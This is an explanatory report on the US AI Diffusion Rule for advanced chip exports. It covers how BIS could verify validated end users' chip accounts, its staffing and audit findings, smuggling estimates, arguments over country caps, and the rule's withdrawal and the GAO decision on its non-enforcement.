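VEUs would have supplied most of the figures in their chip accounts themselves, so BIS needed ways to check the figures. The rule allowed it to visit a data center, ask for records, read a yearly security assessment, and compare what sellers and buyers reported. A company applying for national VEU status also had to explain how it would show that its chips had not left the country.

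### What each check could confirm

To apply the limits and the conditions on use, BIS needed to know whether a chip existed, where it was, who owned it and how it was being used, and no single check covered all four.

| Check | Existence | Location | Ownership | Use |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Visit to the site | Yes, for the chips inspected | Yes, on that day | Partly, from invoices and contracts | Partly, from usage logs |
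| Yearly security assessment | Indirectly, through the operator's inventory | Only for the sites assessed | No | No |
| Comparison of sellers' and buyers' reports | Yes, at delivery | Declared destination only | Yes, at delivery | No |
| National VEU's location plan | Yes, for chips that respond | Roughly | No | No |

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) required validated end users (VEUs) to cooperate with its audits of their records and facilities. VEUs also had to produce records during end-use checks, in which a US official visits a buyer to confirm that it still has the goods and is using them as promised. The paragraph on audits sets no schedule, so BIS would have decided which sites to visit and how often.

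BIS notifies the company or its government before these visits, so they are rarely a surprise. If either refuses access, the officer can only rate the check "unverified." Advance notice would probably have mattered less at a data center than at a small trading company, since an operator that had sold 10,000 chips could hardly get them back in a week.

The yearly FedRAMP assessment covers security controls that include keeping an accurate inventory of equipment, so the outside assessor would have had reason to look at the operator's chip records. But BIS did not ask the assessor to confirm the chip account or compare it with the limits, so an operator with good security could still have reported the wrong number. The assessment requirement did not start until January 2026, so a VEU could have filed its August 2025 account without being assessed.

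### Finding a chip by timing a signal

BIS gave one example of how a national VEU might show that its chips were still in the country, which was to measure how long signals took to travel between the chips and nearby servers. In a typical design, a trusted server sends the chip a random number, the chip signs it with a secret key built into its hardware, and the server times the reply. Light travels through optical fiber at about 200 kilometers per millisecond, and the signal has to go both ways, so

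**maximum distance in kilometers = 200 × round-trip time in milliseconds ÷ 2**

A reply within 5 milliseconds means the chip is no more than 500 kilometers away. Slow equipment or an indirect route can make a chip seem farther away than it is, but not closer, so a slow reply is only weak evidence that the chip is far away.

Suppose the trusted server is in Singapore and the chips are at the site in Nusajaya, Malaysia. The nearest part of China is about 2,000 kilometers away, so a reply from there would take about 20 milliseconds. A reply within 5 milliseconds would rule out China, but it would not show that the chips were in Malaysia, because Nusajaya is just across a narrow strait from Singapore, which had its own allocation. The method was much better suited to detecting diversion to China than to applying separate caps to neighboring countries.

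It also works only for chips that are switched on and connected. A chip that does not respond might be broken, in a crate or in another country, and BIS would have had to send someone to find out.

Some members of Congress wanted to require location checks for far more chips than those held by national VEUs. Senator Tom Cotton introduced the Chip Security Act in May 2025, the month BIS abandoned the Diffusion Rule. As introduced, the bill would require location verification on export-controlled AI chips within 180 days of becoming law. Exporters would also have to tell BIS if they learned that a chip had been diverted or tampered with. In December 2025, Nvidia said it had developed software that could estimate a chip's location from signal delays. Nvidia planned to make the software optional, which limits its value against smuggling because a buyer planning to divert chips would not install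 it.

### What a comparison of records would miss

BIS could have found some errors in a chip account from Washington, but finding others would have required a visit. The following table applies this distinction to the national VEU in Brazil with 116,000 H100s.

| Error in the account | Could BIS find it by comparing records? | Other evidence it might need |
|---|---|---|
| The VEU leaves out a delivery of 5,000 chips | Yes, if the supplier reported it | None |
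| The VEU and a buyer both claim the same 3,000 chips | Yes, if the accounts name both parties | Serial numbers, if the two disagree |
| The VEU reports 2,000 working chips as scrapped | No | Disposal records and a visit |
| 2,000 chips leave the country but stay in the account | Not if they left without a license | A visit or a location check |
| The VEU buys 2,000 used chips that nobody reported | No | A visit |
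| The VEU uses its chips for a banned training run | No | Usage logs |

An operator could have had a reason to report more chips than it had, to hide secret sales, or fewer, to hide that it was over its limit.

An inspector looking for missing chips would not have to count them all. The Brazilian operator's 116,000 chips would fill 14,500 servers with eight chips each. Suppose 1 percent of the servers are gone. If the inspector picks *n* servers at random from the operator's list and asks to see each one, the chance of finding at least one missing is about

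**1 − 0.99ⁿ**

If 1 percent of the declared servers were missing, an inspector who checked 300 at random would have about a 95 percent chance of finding at least one missing. At two minutes per server, the inspection would take ten hours. If 5 percent were missing, the inspector would need to check only about 60 for the same chance.

This method requires a list that identifies each server, and the chip account did not provide one, so the inspector would have had to use the operator's own equipment register.

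Picking servers from the register also cannot reveal chips that the operator left off it. To find those, the inspector would have to choose machines in the building and look them up in the register. Even then, the inspector would miss chips at a site BIS did not know about. Suppliers' reports would have been more useful for detecting undeclared chips, because they could show that the operator had received more chips than it declared. A visit was the better way to check whether the operator still had the chips it declared.

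### The staff available to check

The 800 extra submissions BIS expected amounted to less than 3 percent of the roughly 30,500 license applications it processed in 2025. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Annual Report to Congress* for fiscal year 2025 gives an average processing time of 62 days. In a July 2026 letter published by the Senate Banking Committee (2026), Senator Elizabeth Warren, its senior Democrat, called this a stark increase from 38 days in 2023. The average had already reached 60 days in 2024, before the Trump administration took office. At that pace, BIS would have struggled to keep its promise to decide on universal VEU applications within 30 days.

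Checking the accounts would also have required enforcement staff. In July 2026, Jeffrey Kessler, the head of BIS, told Congress that these resources were "spread too thin" and that his officials had more cases and leads than they could handle. The first three rows of the table come from his testimony (Kessler 2026, *FY27 BIS Budget*), and the last comes from Mondaq's *BIS seeks significant funding increase for FY 2027 impacting export controls enforcement*.

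| Resource | Fiscal year 2026 | Requested for fiscal year 2027 |
|---|---|---|
| Enforcement officials overseas | 25 | 65 |
| Enforcement positions | 299 | 669 |
| Enforcement budget | $122 million | $301 million |
| Total BIS budget | $235 million | $450 million |

BIS had fewer people when the rule was due to start. It had 12 export control officers overseas in June 2025, according to Axios' *BIS head defends budget hike request* (2025). Its enforcement unit had 247 positions in fiscal year 2024 and its licensing unit had 218, according to Export Compliance Daily's *BIS Needs Better Communication About Export Licenses With Other Agencies GAO Says* (2025). That article covered *Export Controls* (2025), in which the Government Accountability Office (GAO), Congress's auditor of federal agencies, recommended better workforce planning.

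In the fiscal year that ended in September 2025, BIS completed 1,840 end-use checks in 73 countries. All but 54 took place after the goods had shipped. Overseas officers did about 88 percent of the checks, or roughly 135 each if there were 12 officers all year.

The number of VEU sites would have depended on how many companies BIS approved. If it had approved 20, each with ten data centers in tier two, visiting every site after each twice-yearly report would have meant 400 visits a year, a little over a fifth of the checks BIS completed in fiscal year 2025. That would have been heavy but manageable, and BIS could have reduced the load by concentrating on the largest sites.

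Ordinary licensees and small buyers would have been harder to check. If orders of 500 H100s had used up a country's whole allocation, BIS would have had 100 buyers to check in that country. For small orders, BIS also would not have known from the certificates how many chips to look for.

Where BIS has no officer, it can ask the Commerce Department's trade promotion staff to do a check. In a review of firearms exports, GAO warned that the same employee might help a foreign distributor buy American goods and later have to inspect that distributor. The rule could have created the same conflict in many tier-two countries, where the department also wanted American companies to sell more chips.

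### What auditors found

Two audits from 2026 suggest that BIS had trouble with record-keeping as well as staffing. Both covered the end-use checks that BIS would have used for data-center VEUs, though neither examined those VEUs.

The Commerce Department Office of Inspector General's *Audit of the Bureau of Industry and Security's Enforcement of Russia and Belarus Export Controls* (2026) found that BIS specialists chose which shipments to check by searching millions of records by hand, often in spreadsheets. Their case system could not merge data from several sources or import records from the export systems. BIS would have faced the same problem when comparing VEUs' accounts with suppliers' filings. A program could do most of that work if VEUs and suppliers filed in a standard format, but BIS had not specified one.

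The auditors also examined 157 end-use checks from fiscal years 2022 and 2023. For 111 of them, the case system lacked shipping records or other supporting evidence. The specialists later found additional documents for 79 of these, but had nothing for seven others, not even the officer's report. Without the earlier evidence, an inspector returning to a data center could not have told whether its chips had changed since the last visit.

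BIS disputed some of the auditors' criticism. They had stressed that it checked less than 1 percent of exported items, and BIS replied that most US exports are outside its jurisdiction or pose little risk. It added that almost 20 percent of its checks related to Russia and Belarus had unfavorable results, which it took as evidence that it was choosing the right targets. This is a fair point, but in 94 of those 132 cases the officer could not complete the check, so BIS still did not know what had happened to the goods.

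The auditors recommended that BIS work out how many high-risk shipments it needed to check. BIS refused, arguing that a target would encourage officers to rush. A target would have been easier to set for VEUs than for exports in general, because BIS would have had a list of approved companies and could have required a visit to each large site every year.

The Commerce Department Office of Inspector General's *Audit of the Bureau of Industry and Security's Enforcement Efforts* (June 2026) looked at checks in China and Hong Kong. From fiscal year 2020 to 2024, BIS selected 642 shipments there for a check, out of more than 9.3 million exports. Of these checks, 99 were still open in the case system, and officers had never carried out 23 of them. BIS managers learned of the problem from the auditors because the system could not alert them to overdue checks. The same managers might not have noticed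 a late or missing chip account.

### How many chips reached China unlawfully

Estimates of chip smuggling give some idea of how much BIS was missing under its existing controls. The most detailed is Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026), which put the total smuggled through the end of 2025 at between 290,000 and 1.6 million H100 equivalents, with 90 percent confidence. Its median estimate was 660,000, or about 13 times the Diffusion Rule's allocation for one country.

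Epoch began with the diverted or missing chips documented in indictments and investigative reporting, which came to nearly 300,000 H100 equivalents. It then raised the estimate because much smuggling goes undetected. The low end of the range is close to the documented amount, while the median implies that investigators and journalists had found a little under half of the smuggled chips. That fraction is the weakest part of the estimate because nobody can directly count undetected cases.

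Epoch calculated that its median estimate of 660,000 H100 equivalents would be about a third of China's total computing power. ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* gives a larger total, about 2.8 million, partly because it includes chips abroad that Chinese users can access remotely. Epoch's median would be just under a quarter of that total.

In March 2026, federal prosecutors in New York charged three people with conspiring to unlawfully export $2.5 billion of servers to China. BIS co-led the investigation. At an assumed price of $300,000 for a server with eight H100s, that sum would buy about 67,000 chips, more than a country's entire three-year allocation.

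These figures do not show how well the Diffusion Rule's accounts would have worked, because the smuggled chips were not covered by them. A worldwide license requirement and regular accounts would have given investigators more information. But a company willing to smuggle chips would also have been willing to file a false account, so BIS would still have needed inspections to catch it.

### Penalties

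If a VEU broke its conditions, BIS could revoke its status in one country or worldwide and refuse it chip allocations or export licenses. The VEU could also face the usual penalties for export violations under US law, including civil fines of up to twice the value of the unlawful transaction and, for willful violations, up to 20 years in prison.

Revocation was probably the most useful of these, since BIS could do it without a trial. In September 2025, BIS revoked VEU status on a large scale, withdrawing approvals that had let foreign-owned chip plants in China import American equipment without individual licenses. It described this as closing a loophole and did not accuse the plants of false reporting. Losing VEU status would have stopped new deliveries to a data-center operator under that approval, but it would not have removed the chips already installed.

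Civil and criminal penalties in BIS cases also rose, from about $16 million in 2024 to $324 million in 2025, and in February 2026 BIS announced a $252 million settlement with Applied Materials, a maker of chip-manufacturing equipment. But the Commerce Department Office of Inspector General found that BIS generally takes four to five years to investigate and close a case. If BIS had opened a case over a false chip account in August 2025, it might not have closed it until 2029 or 2030, while the country allocations and the published limits for national VEUs ran only through 2027.

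## The arguments for and against the allocations

Even some of the Diffusion Rule's fiercest critics agreed that the United States should keep its most advanced chips away from the Chinese military. They doubted that limiting how many chips Brazil or Poland could buy would help. The case for such a limit runs as follows:

1. Developers need large clusters of advanced chips to train the most capable models.
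2. Hostile governments can steal or divert chips and models more easily once they are abroad.
3. A limit on quantity keeps foreign clusters smaller than those at the frontier.
4. Buyers have no other supplier with equally good chips.
5. The limit therefore gives the United States security and bargaining power at a tolerable cost.

In the rule itself, the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) based its case on concerns about computing clusters and theft. *Understanding the Artificial Intelligence Diffusion Framework* (Heim, 2025), a paper for the research organization RAND, puts more emphasis on bargaining power. It describes computing power as leverage that Washington could use to shape how AI spreads. A month before the rule, *The AI Export Dilemma* (Winter-Levy, 2024) had described control, diffusion and leverage as competing strategies. BIS tried to combine them by limiting sales, readily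 approving them up to a fixed amount, and offering larger amounts to governments that gave assurances.

### Large clusters and better methods

BIS pointed out that leading developers had increased the computing power used to train their largest models by many orders of magnitude in a decade and planned far larger clusters by 2030. If that trend continued, a country without such clusters could not train a frontier model.

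Days after BIS published the rule, the Chinese company DeepSeek released R1, a model that got unusually good results from limited hardware. The American Action Forum, a Washington policy institute, took DeepSeek's success as a sign that better methods can make up for a lack of computing power. According to Brookings, Chinese labs concentrate on efficiency partly because they have trouble getting enough chips and capital. Graylin and Rosenwasser argued in 2026 that export controls cannot stop the spread of frontier AI.

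The American AI developer Anthropic drew the opposite lesson from DeepSeek. Its *Comment on the Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025) quoted DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, who called the chip embargo his main constraint and said Chinese companies needed twice the computing power for the same results. It also cited Epoch AI's finding that since late 2021, American labs had increased their training computation fivefold a year and Chinese labs threefold. At those rates, the ratio of American to Chinese training computation grows by two-thirds every year, or more than fourfold in three years. This is good evidence that scarce chips hold developers back. But China faced a near-ban on the best chips, so its experience is weak evidence of what a cap of 50,000 H100s would do.

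Better methods also help the developers with the largest clusters, so a country with a tenth of a frontier cluster does not catch up just because training becomes cheaper. It does get closer to any fixed level of ability. Suppose the computation needed for a given result halves every year. A developer with a tenth of today's frontier cluster could then match today's best model in

**log₂ 10 ≈ 3.3 years**

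without buying another chip.

Whether this defeats the case for a cap depends on its purpose. BIS wanted the United States to stay ahead, and a cap can help with that even as methods improve. But BIS also feared that AI would help people without specialist training make chemical or biological weapons. That danger depends on what a model can do, regardless of which country leads, so a cap can only delay it.

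Inference also weakens the link to large clusters, because companies can run finished models in many ordinary data centers, and demand for this work was growing quickly. An Nvidia source told The National (2025) that the rule would make it harder for countries such as the United Arab Emirates to build capacity for uses unrelated to frontier AI. BIS answered that it had left API access unrestricted, so a Polish hospital could use a model running in Germany. Remote access would not suit every customer. Microsoft's *The Trump administration can avoid a strategic misstep* (2025) argued that the company had to build abroad so that local businesses could get fast responses. Glueck, the Oracle executive, asked about banks that run cloud services in their own data centers and governments that want a national cloud.

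### Theft and diversion

Glueck called concerns about diversion "unfounded." He wrote that suppliers and cloud companies keep close track of their chips, and that data centers large enough to train a frontier model use so much power that "you can see them from Mars."

Epoch AI's estimate of smuggling to China supports BIS's general concern about diversion. But it covers every kind of seller, so it does not refute Glueck's narrower claim that nobody could secretly divert large quantities from American cloud providers. His point about power is also partly right, because a satellite image can reveal a site's size, though not who is using its chips.

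Anthropic's examples of smuggling vary in strength. It cited a Singapore case in which prosecutors alleged a $390 million fraud involving servers with Nvidia chips. It also cited 53,000 banned chips that went to China through a South Korean company and were worth $12 million in total. That is about $226 per chip, far too little for advanced AI chips.

Smuggling, even if common, does not by itself show that countries need caps. A worldwide license requirement lets BIS examine a suspicious buyer whether or not the buyer's country has reached a limit, and Microsoft argued that secure, certified data centers would reduce diversion. A cap offers more protection than either measure if a friendly government later changes sides or seizes a data center. The operator's security measures may then be useless, but the cap will have limited how many chips the government can seize.

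### A limit on countries or on clusters

BIS was worried about very large clusters, but it limited the computing power of whole countries. Glueck wanted BIS to identify who controlled the very large sites and who their customers were, and to regulate only those sites. The Center for a New American Security (CNAS, 2025), a think tank, suggested a version of this in its comment on the rule, in case the administration weakened the rule's protections. Licenses would require sellers of computing power to check the identity of customers who used it at frontier scale.

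These proposals would have spared most ordinary users but needed more supervision, because an operator can enlarge a small cluster after the sale or rent computing power from several providers. The best argument for a country cap is its simplicity, since BIS could add up a country's licenses without inspecting data centers. However, thirty small buyers could have pooled their chips without using any of the allocation.

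The caps were also less severe in total than a limit of 50,000 per country suggests. Tier two had some 150 countries, so the allocations added up to about 7.5 million H100s, roughly half of what Epoch AI estimates chipmakers had delivered worldwide by late 2025. Much of that would have gone unused while a few countries ran short, so it would have been better to divide the total according to each country's actual use of AI.

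### Chinese chips as a substitute

Many critics predicted that capped countries would turn to China. In *Flood the Zone or Circle the Wagons*, Glueck (2024) wrote that the draft framework "guarantees" that the United States would cede most of the world's advanced AI installations to China. Microsoft called the published rule a "gift" to China's AI sector and compared the situation to 5G mobile networks, where Chinese suppliers had risen rapidly.

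For this to happen, China would need to make competitive chips, and enough of them to export. Huawei's Ascend 910C was a reasonable product. Anthropic gave its peak 16-bit rate as 780 teraflops, which makes its TPP 12,480, or about 79 percent of an H100's. A buyer could have matched a full country allocation with about 63,000 of them. But by Anthropic's figures, Nvidia's newer GB200 was more than three times as fast and performed twice as many operations per watt. Software was another obstacle. DeepSeek reportedly thought Chinese chips and software were years away from being a viable alternative.

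The larger problem was supply. Anthropic cited a CSIS study that found only 20 percent of Huawei's 910B chips were free of defects, and that this share had not improved between 2020 and 2025. The law firm Steptoe put China's total computing capacity at about a tenth of America's in 2025. Chhabra (2025) noted in Senate testimony that Xi Jinping had conceded in April that China lacked "key core technologies" in AI.

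Smuggling is perhaps the most telling evidence that Huawei had no good chips to spare. Chinese buyers would hardly have gone to the trouble and expense of smuggling on the scale Epoch estimates if Huawei could have supplied them. Any large export order would have taken Huawei chips from Chinese developers who were already short of them.

The prediction that Chinese chips would quickly replace American ones looks wrong for 2025 and 2026. BIS never enforced the caps, so nobody knows how many buyers would have tried to buy from Huawei, but Huawei could not have filled many large orders. The critics might still have been right over ten years. Beijing could have subsidized exports to win customers, and a country that expected an American cap to continue would have had good reason to help a rival supplier grow.

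Harithas described a subtler risk, that countries would slowly drift away from American technology, starting with models. Because the rule did not restrict open-weight models, tier-two countries had a reason to build on them, and Chinese developers were strong in that field. Chinese labs have since taken the lead in open-weight models, though not because of the rule. A country can also run a Chinese model on Nvidia chips, so American control of hardware does not guarantee that countries will use American AI.

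A related objection was that American controls push China to develop its own chips faster. Alan Estevez, who headed BIS when it issued the rule, rejected this the day after its release, saying that China's drive for self-sufficiency came before the controls and had "nothing to do with" them. The drive did come first, but he probably overstated its independence from the controls, since losing access to foreign chips gives Chinese companies a strong reason to buy Huawei's. The objection also applies much more to the direct controls on China than to a cap on Brazil, which would help Huawei only if Brazilian buyers turned to it.

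### Lost sales and bargaining power

Companies that make and sell chips expected to lose business. Nvidia said that the rule would "do nothing to enhance U.S. security" and that it covered technology already available in gaming PCs, although the rule had an exception for gaming hardware. John Neuffer, president of the Semiconductor Industry Association, warned of "ceding strategic markets to our competitors," according to Mobile World Live. Glueck, writing about a draft, claimed that the rule would shrink the global market for American chip companies by 80 percent. That figure is hard to believe for the published rule, which did not restrict purchases in the United States and barely restricted them in the 18 partner countries.

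A cap reduces a chipmaker's total sales only if it leaves the company with unsold chips. Researchers at CNAS wrote that in 2026, chip production had become a binding constraint on the growth of computing power. If a cap had kept chips out of India, Nvidia could therefore probably have sold most of them to other buyers. It would have lost sales later, once supply caught up with demand and some former customers had found other suppliers.

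Anthropic used the same shortage to argue for the caps. It expected too few chips and too little electrical equipment to build quickly both at home and abroad, and it wanted the United States to come first. The caps would also have left more chips for American AI developers, including Anthropic. Nvidia, by contrast, gained from having as many bidders as possible.

Anthropic warned that without controls, the United States might depend on foreign data centers within three to five years. It is too early to judge that forecast, but the evidence so far points against it. Epoch AI found in 2026 that the United States still dominated the list of the world's largest AI data centers, more than a year after BIS abandoned the rule. In any case, country caps were a less direct way to keep American companies' data centers in the United States than the rule's limits on the share of its chips that a universal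 VEU could place abroad.

A cap gives Washington bargaining power only over countries whose buyers expect to reach it. Malaysia planned large data centers, so it had a strong reason to negotiate. Poland was using less than a tenth of its cap, its deputy digital affairs minister, Dariusz Standerski, told a Polish broadcaster. The cap therefore gave Washington little immediate leverage over Poland, but it still offended the Polish government.

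### How BIS sorted the countries

BIS had two criteria for tier one, a government's safeguards against diversion and how the country's industry was likely to use AI. But it did not publish an assessment of any country, so governments in tier two could not tell which criterion they had failed to meet.

The division of the European Union between tiers one and two was the hardest allocation to explain. Wójtowicz and Zaręba (2025), in *U.S. Imposes Export Restrictions on Advanced Integrated Circuits*, noted that tier two included every member admitted since 2004, as well as Greece, Luxembourg and Portugal. Austria was the only other EU member in tier two. NATO membership does not explain the pattern, because Ireland, which is not a member, was in tier one, while Portugal and Luxembourg, both founding members, were in tier two.

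Unnamed sources quoted by the trade publication DIGITIMES guessed that BIS was worried about pro-Russian leaders or about countries close to rivals of the United States. Neither guess fits all 17 countries. Luxembourg, one of the 17, borders only Belgium, France and Germany, which were all in tier one. Finland was also in tier one, despite its long border with Russia. Another guess is that BIS put more weight on the size of each country's AI industry, which would fit its second criterion.

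On the day the rule was released, two members of the European Commission called the EU "an economic opportunity for the US, not a security risk" (*Joint Statement by Executive Vice-President Henna Virkkunen and Commissioner Maroš Šefčovič*). Members of the European Parliament (2025) objected that the tiers divided the single market and endangered the EU's common approach to AI. Their objection had a practical basis, because a German company that bought chips under the tier-one exception had to promise not to resell them to a Polish company without permission, although goods normally move freely between the two countries.

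Poland's embassy in Washington asked for an explanation, according to Notes from Poland (2025). Standerski said that the limit would not hold back Polish AI in 2025 or 2026 but would be a problem in the long term. He later said that the Biden administration could not give a specific reason for Poland's status. The computer scientist Piotr Sankowski concluded that tier-two countries "should forget about developing their own superintelligence."

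Switzerland's economics minister, Guy Parmelin, asked whether the Americans had security concerns or wanted to slow Swiss development, according to Swissinfo's *Switzerland caught in middle of US-China race for AI dominance*. The Swiss nonprofit CH++ estimated that the country's 20 largest companies could easily use about 60 percent of the allocation. The 10,752 Nvidia chips already in Alps, Switzerland's national supercomputer, would not have counted toward the allocation because they were installed before 2025. Its operators were more worried about an upgrade between 2028 and 2032, a period for which BIS had set no allocation. The Swiss government also hired a Washington lobbying firm, Swissinfo reported.

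India objected mainly to the size of its allocation. In February 2025, President Trump and Prime Minister Modi agreed to speed up the construction of American AI infrastructure in India, which was hard to reconcile with a cap on American chips. *The India-U.S. TRUST Initiative* (Chaudhuri and Mohanty, 2025) summarized a meeting that April of officials, companies and researchers from both countries. The participants considered the rule's purpose sound but wanted the caps to reflect a country's population, its use of AI and its friendliness to the United States. An American chip executive expected India to exceed its allocation soon and noted that the allocation would cover only about 17,000 of the faster next-generation chips.

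Some of the alarm in India rested on a misreading of the rule. The Takshashila Institution, an Indian think tank, pointed out in *Do the AI Diffusion Rules mean India cannot get more than 50,000* (2025) that Indian companies had other routes to chips, including national VEU status. But it added that predictable approval would depend on continued talks between the US and Indian governments, which no Indian company could control.

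*Tighter US chip rules offer challenges and opportunities* (Pasquali, 2025) reported that some industry experts saw advantages for the United Arab Emirates and Saudi Arabia, although no Middle Eastern country was in tier one. Both countries already needed licenses for advanced chips, so the new terms were an improvement. The same terms were a loss for Poland, which had not needed licenses.

### Any cap, these numbers or the paperwork

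Much of the opposition was to particular parts of the rule. The table lists the objections raised by the main companies and at the Indian meeting separately.

| Who | Any cap on quantity | These numbers or this country list | Paperwork and security standards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nvidia | Opposed | Opposed as part of the whole rule | A "regulatory morass" |
| Glueck, for Oracle | Would restrict only dangerous uses and certain very large users | Too low for ordinary cloud services | FedRAMP High too costly for commercial sites |
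| Microsoft | Opposed | Take friendly countries out of tier two | Keep the security standards, simplify the rest |
| Anthropic | Supported | More chips for countries that sign agreements, fewer in small orders | More money for BIS to enforce the rule |
| Indian meeting | Accepted the purpose | Base the caps on population, AI use and friendliness | Simplify |

Microsoft's main complaint was that customers in tier two worried they would be unable to buy more computing power later. A company planning a long investment might choose a supplier partly on that basis. This objection applies to almost any cap, however generous, because customers cannot be sure that it will rise with their needs. The 50 percent limit for American universal VEUs would not have been a problem for Microsoft itself, which expected to keep a solid majority of its computing power in the United States. It planned to spend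 $80 billion on AI infrastructure that year, more than half of it there.

Anthropic wanted BIS to put the rule into effect on time and then tighten parts of it. It calculated that the 1,700 H100s a buyer could order without a license were worth about $40 million, and it asked the government to choose a lower threshold. It also proposed letting tier-two countries obtain more chips by signing agreements with the United States. Countries at high risk of smuggling would have to sign one before hosting data centers with more than 50,000 chips from American companies. They would have to align their export controls with Washington's, act against smuggling and remote access from China, and stop their companies from working with the Chinese military.

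The Semiconductor Industry Association told BIS in formal comments that the rule was "flawed and warrants a significant rethink." A May 2025 Carnegie Endowment article argued that some form of country tiers, with a series of changes, was still policymakers' best option. In July, CNAS described the rule's approach as "compute containment" and recommended pairing American leadership in computing power with more active AI diplomacy.

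### The Trump administration's reasons

David Sacks, President Trump's adviser on AI and cryptocurrency, explained the decision to drop the rule at an investment forum in Riyadh on May 13, 2025. Maccioni, Saba and colleagues reported for Reuters that he objected to the rule's basic purpose, saying it "literally restricted" the spread of American technology around the world. He thought there had been "a great deal of misunderstanding" about the diversion of chips and saw no such risk in supplying a friend like Saudi Arabia. He said the United States had set out to keep chips from countries of concern and had never meant to restrict its friends.

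Sacks described the older controls accurately, but BIS had deliberately gone further in January. His reply is a stronger argument against the caps than against licensing, because a government that trusts Saudi Arabia may still want to know whether a particular Saudi buyer is a front for a Chinese company.

Sacks's approach did not get chips to the Gulf quickly. Just Security noted that the older license requirements for Saudi Arabia and the United Arab Emirates remained in force and that approvals were slow. The Commerce Department did not authorize a shipment of 35,000 Nvidia Blackwell processors until November 2025. The rule that Sacks had criticized in Riyadh would have given Gulf buyers a presumption of approval for their first 50,000 H100 equivalents.

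## How the rule was withdrawn and what stayed in law

The Commerce Department announced in a press release on May 13, 2025 that BIS would not enforce the Diffusion Rule. A press release cannot amend a regulation, so the country allocations and the VEU limits remained in US law until BIS rescinded the rule on November 19, 2026.

### The announcement of May 2025

Commerce called the rule's policies "ill-conceived and counterproductive" and said it had told enforcement officials not to apply them. It planned to publish a regulation formalizing the rescission and to issue a replacement later.

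The Commerce Department released two versions of this announcement. It wrote in the PDF, dated May 12, that it had "initiated" a rescission, and on the web page, dated May 13, that it had "announced" one. A reader of the web page could easily have concluded that the rule was already gone. The department later told GAO, Congress's auditor, that it had begun the process but taken no final action.

BIS issued three guidance documents at the same time, none of which replaced the allocations. According to Cassidy Levy Kent's *BIS Reverses Course on AI Diffusion Rule*, they were meant to help exporters comply with existing controls, and one listed warning signs that a buyer might be diverting chips.

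### Unenforced but still codified

An agency changes the Code of Federal Regulations, the official collection of US agencies' rules, by publishing an amendment in the Federal Register that identifies the text to delete or rewrite. Until BIS did this, a supplier still legally needed a license to send 5,000 H100s to Brazil. While its non-enforcement policy lasted, BIS would not punish a supplier for shipping without one.

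Formally rescinding the rule has taken much longer than the announcement suggested. In the government's spring 2025 regulatory agenda, BIS wrote that it intended to rescind "portions" of the rule, which implied that it would keep others. Baker McKenzie's *BIS Revises License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities*, written after BIS changed its China controls in January 2026, noted that the rescission still had not happened. BIS sent a final rule to the White House budget office for review that February, according to Chemical Facility Security News' *BIS Sends AI Action Plan Final Rule to OMB* (2026), but the administration withdrew the draft in March. In April 2026, the code still contained the worldwide license requirement, the model-weight control and the list of tier-one partners.

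When BIS stopped enforcing the Diffusion Rule, exporters asked whether the older license requirement for companies headquartered in tier three, which dated from November 2023, had lapsed too (Holland & Knight, 2026). The Diffusion Rule had moved this requirement from section 744.23 of the regulations to section 742.6, alongside the new worldwide requirement.

About a year later, BIS said in guidance released on a weekend that the older requirement had applied throughout. It said the non-enforcement policy covered only controls based on a chip's destination, in transactions that did not involve tier-three companies. Some suppliers may have read the policy more broadly in the meantime. NTD's *US Takes Step to Halt Nvidia AI Chip Shipments to Chinese Firms* reported that nobody knew how many chips had gone to Chinese companies abroad under this broader reading. BIS did not tell data centers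 to stop using these chips.

BIS could have avoided most of this confusion by listing the paragraphs it would not enforce. The Diffusion Rule had added new controls and rewritten parts of earlier ones, so exporters could not tell from an instruction to ignore "the rule" which text still applied.

### The GAO decision

On November 19, 2025, Senator Elizabeth Warren asked GAO whether Commerce's announcement was itself a rule under the Congressional Review Act. This 1996 law requires an agency to send each new rule to both houses of Congress and the head of GAO before it can take effect. Congress then has 60 days to use special procedures to disapprove the rule.

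GAO answered on May 12, 2026, in *U.S. Department of Commerce, Bureau of Industry and Security* (decision B-337935). It considered the planned rescission of the rule separately from the order to stop enforcing it.

GAO agreed with Commerce that there was no final rescission for Congress to review, because the department had not yet taken the steps needed to repeal the regulation.

GAO disagreed with Commerce about the non-enforcement instruction, finding that it met the Act's definition of a rule. The Act defines a rule, roughly, as an agency statement with future effect that carries out, interprets or sets law or policy. The instruction came from an agency, applied to everyone the Diffusion Rule covered, and changed how the agency would treat them from then on. Commerce objected that the instruction was not final, citing a 2018 appeals court decision, *Soundboard Association v. FTC*. GAO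 replied that the case concerned when a private party can sue an agency, not when Congress can review the agency's action. It also saw nothing provisional about the instruction, since Commerce had not issued it as a draft or asked for comments.

Commerce's better argument was that it was simply using its discretion over enforcement. The Act exempts rules about an agency's own procedures if they do not substantially affect the rights or obligations of outsiders, and GAO had applied this exemption to enforcement policies before. In January 2024, for example, it exempted an Education Department policy that suspended for 12 months the usual penalties for missed student-loan payments. The payments were still due, interest still accrued, and penalties would resume afterward.

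GAO found a closer match in a January 2026 decision about a federal regulator that had stopped requiring certain credit unions to report their overdraft fee income. Both that policy and Commerce's removed obligations. Commerce had suspended the Diffusion Rule's licensing and reporting duties for everyone, as though the rule no longer existed. It had also weakened its case by telling GAO that non-enforcement would have a "significant positive impact on the marketplace and third parties."

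GAO's distinction is sensible because an agency that pursues the worst violations first still gives everyone else a reason to comply, whereas Commerce had publicly told exporters that they no longer needed to.

Under the decision, Commerce should have submitted the non-enforcement policy to Congress before it took effect. But GAO cannot force an agency to submit a rule, and most courts have read the Act as barring lawsuits over a missing submission. Congress could have voted to disapprove the policy, as it did in 2018 with a bulletin on car loans that GAO had found to be a rule. That would have required President Trump's signature or a two-thirds vote in both houses to override his veto. By early June 2026, BIS was again describing the policy as in effect, in its guidance on Chinese companies abroad.

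### What exporters risked

The law firm Pillsbury wrote that companies had to make their own risk-based decisions about compliance. The federal government generally has five years to bring a civil penalty case, so a company could not assume that the officials who had promised not to enforce the rule would still be in charge when that period ended.

Suppose a supplier sent 5,000 H100s to a Brazilian cloud company on July 1, 2025, without the license the regulation required, but after BIS had said it would take no action. The government would have until July 1, 2030, almost 18 months into the next presidential term, to bring a case. The rescission took effect on publication in November 2026 and does not by itself make an earlier shipment lawful.

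The practical risk was probably small. Commerce had publicly told its staff not to enforce the requirement, and a judge would be reluctant to punish the supplier for relying on that statement. GAO's finding that Commerce had skipped a step with Congress would hardly change that, because the supplier had no part in the mistake.

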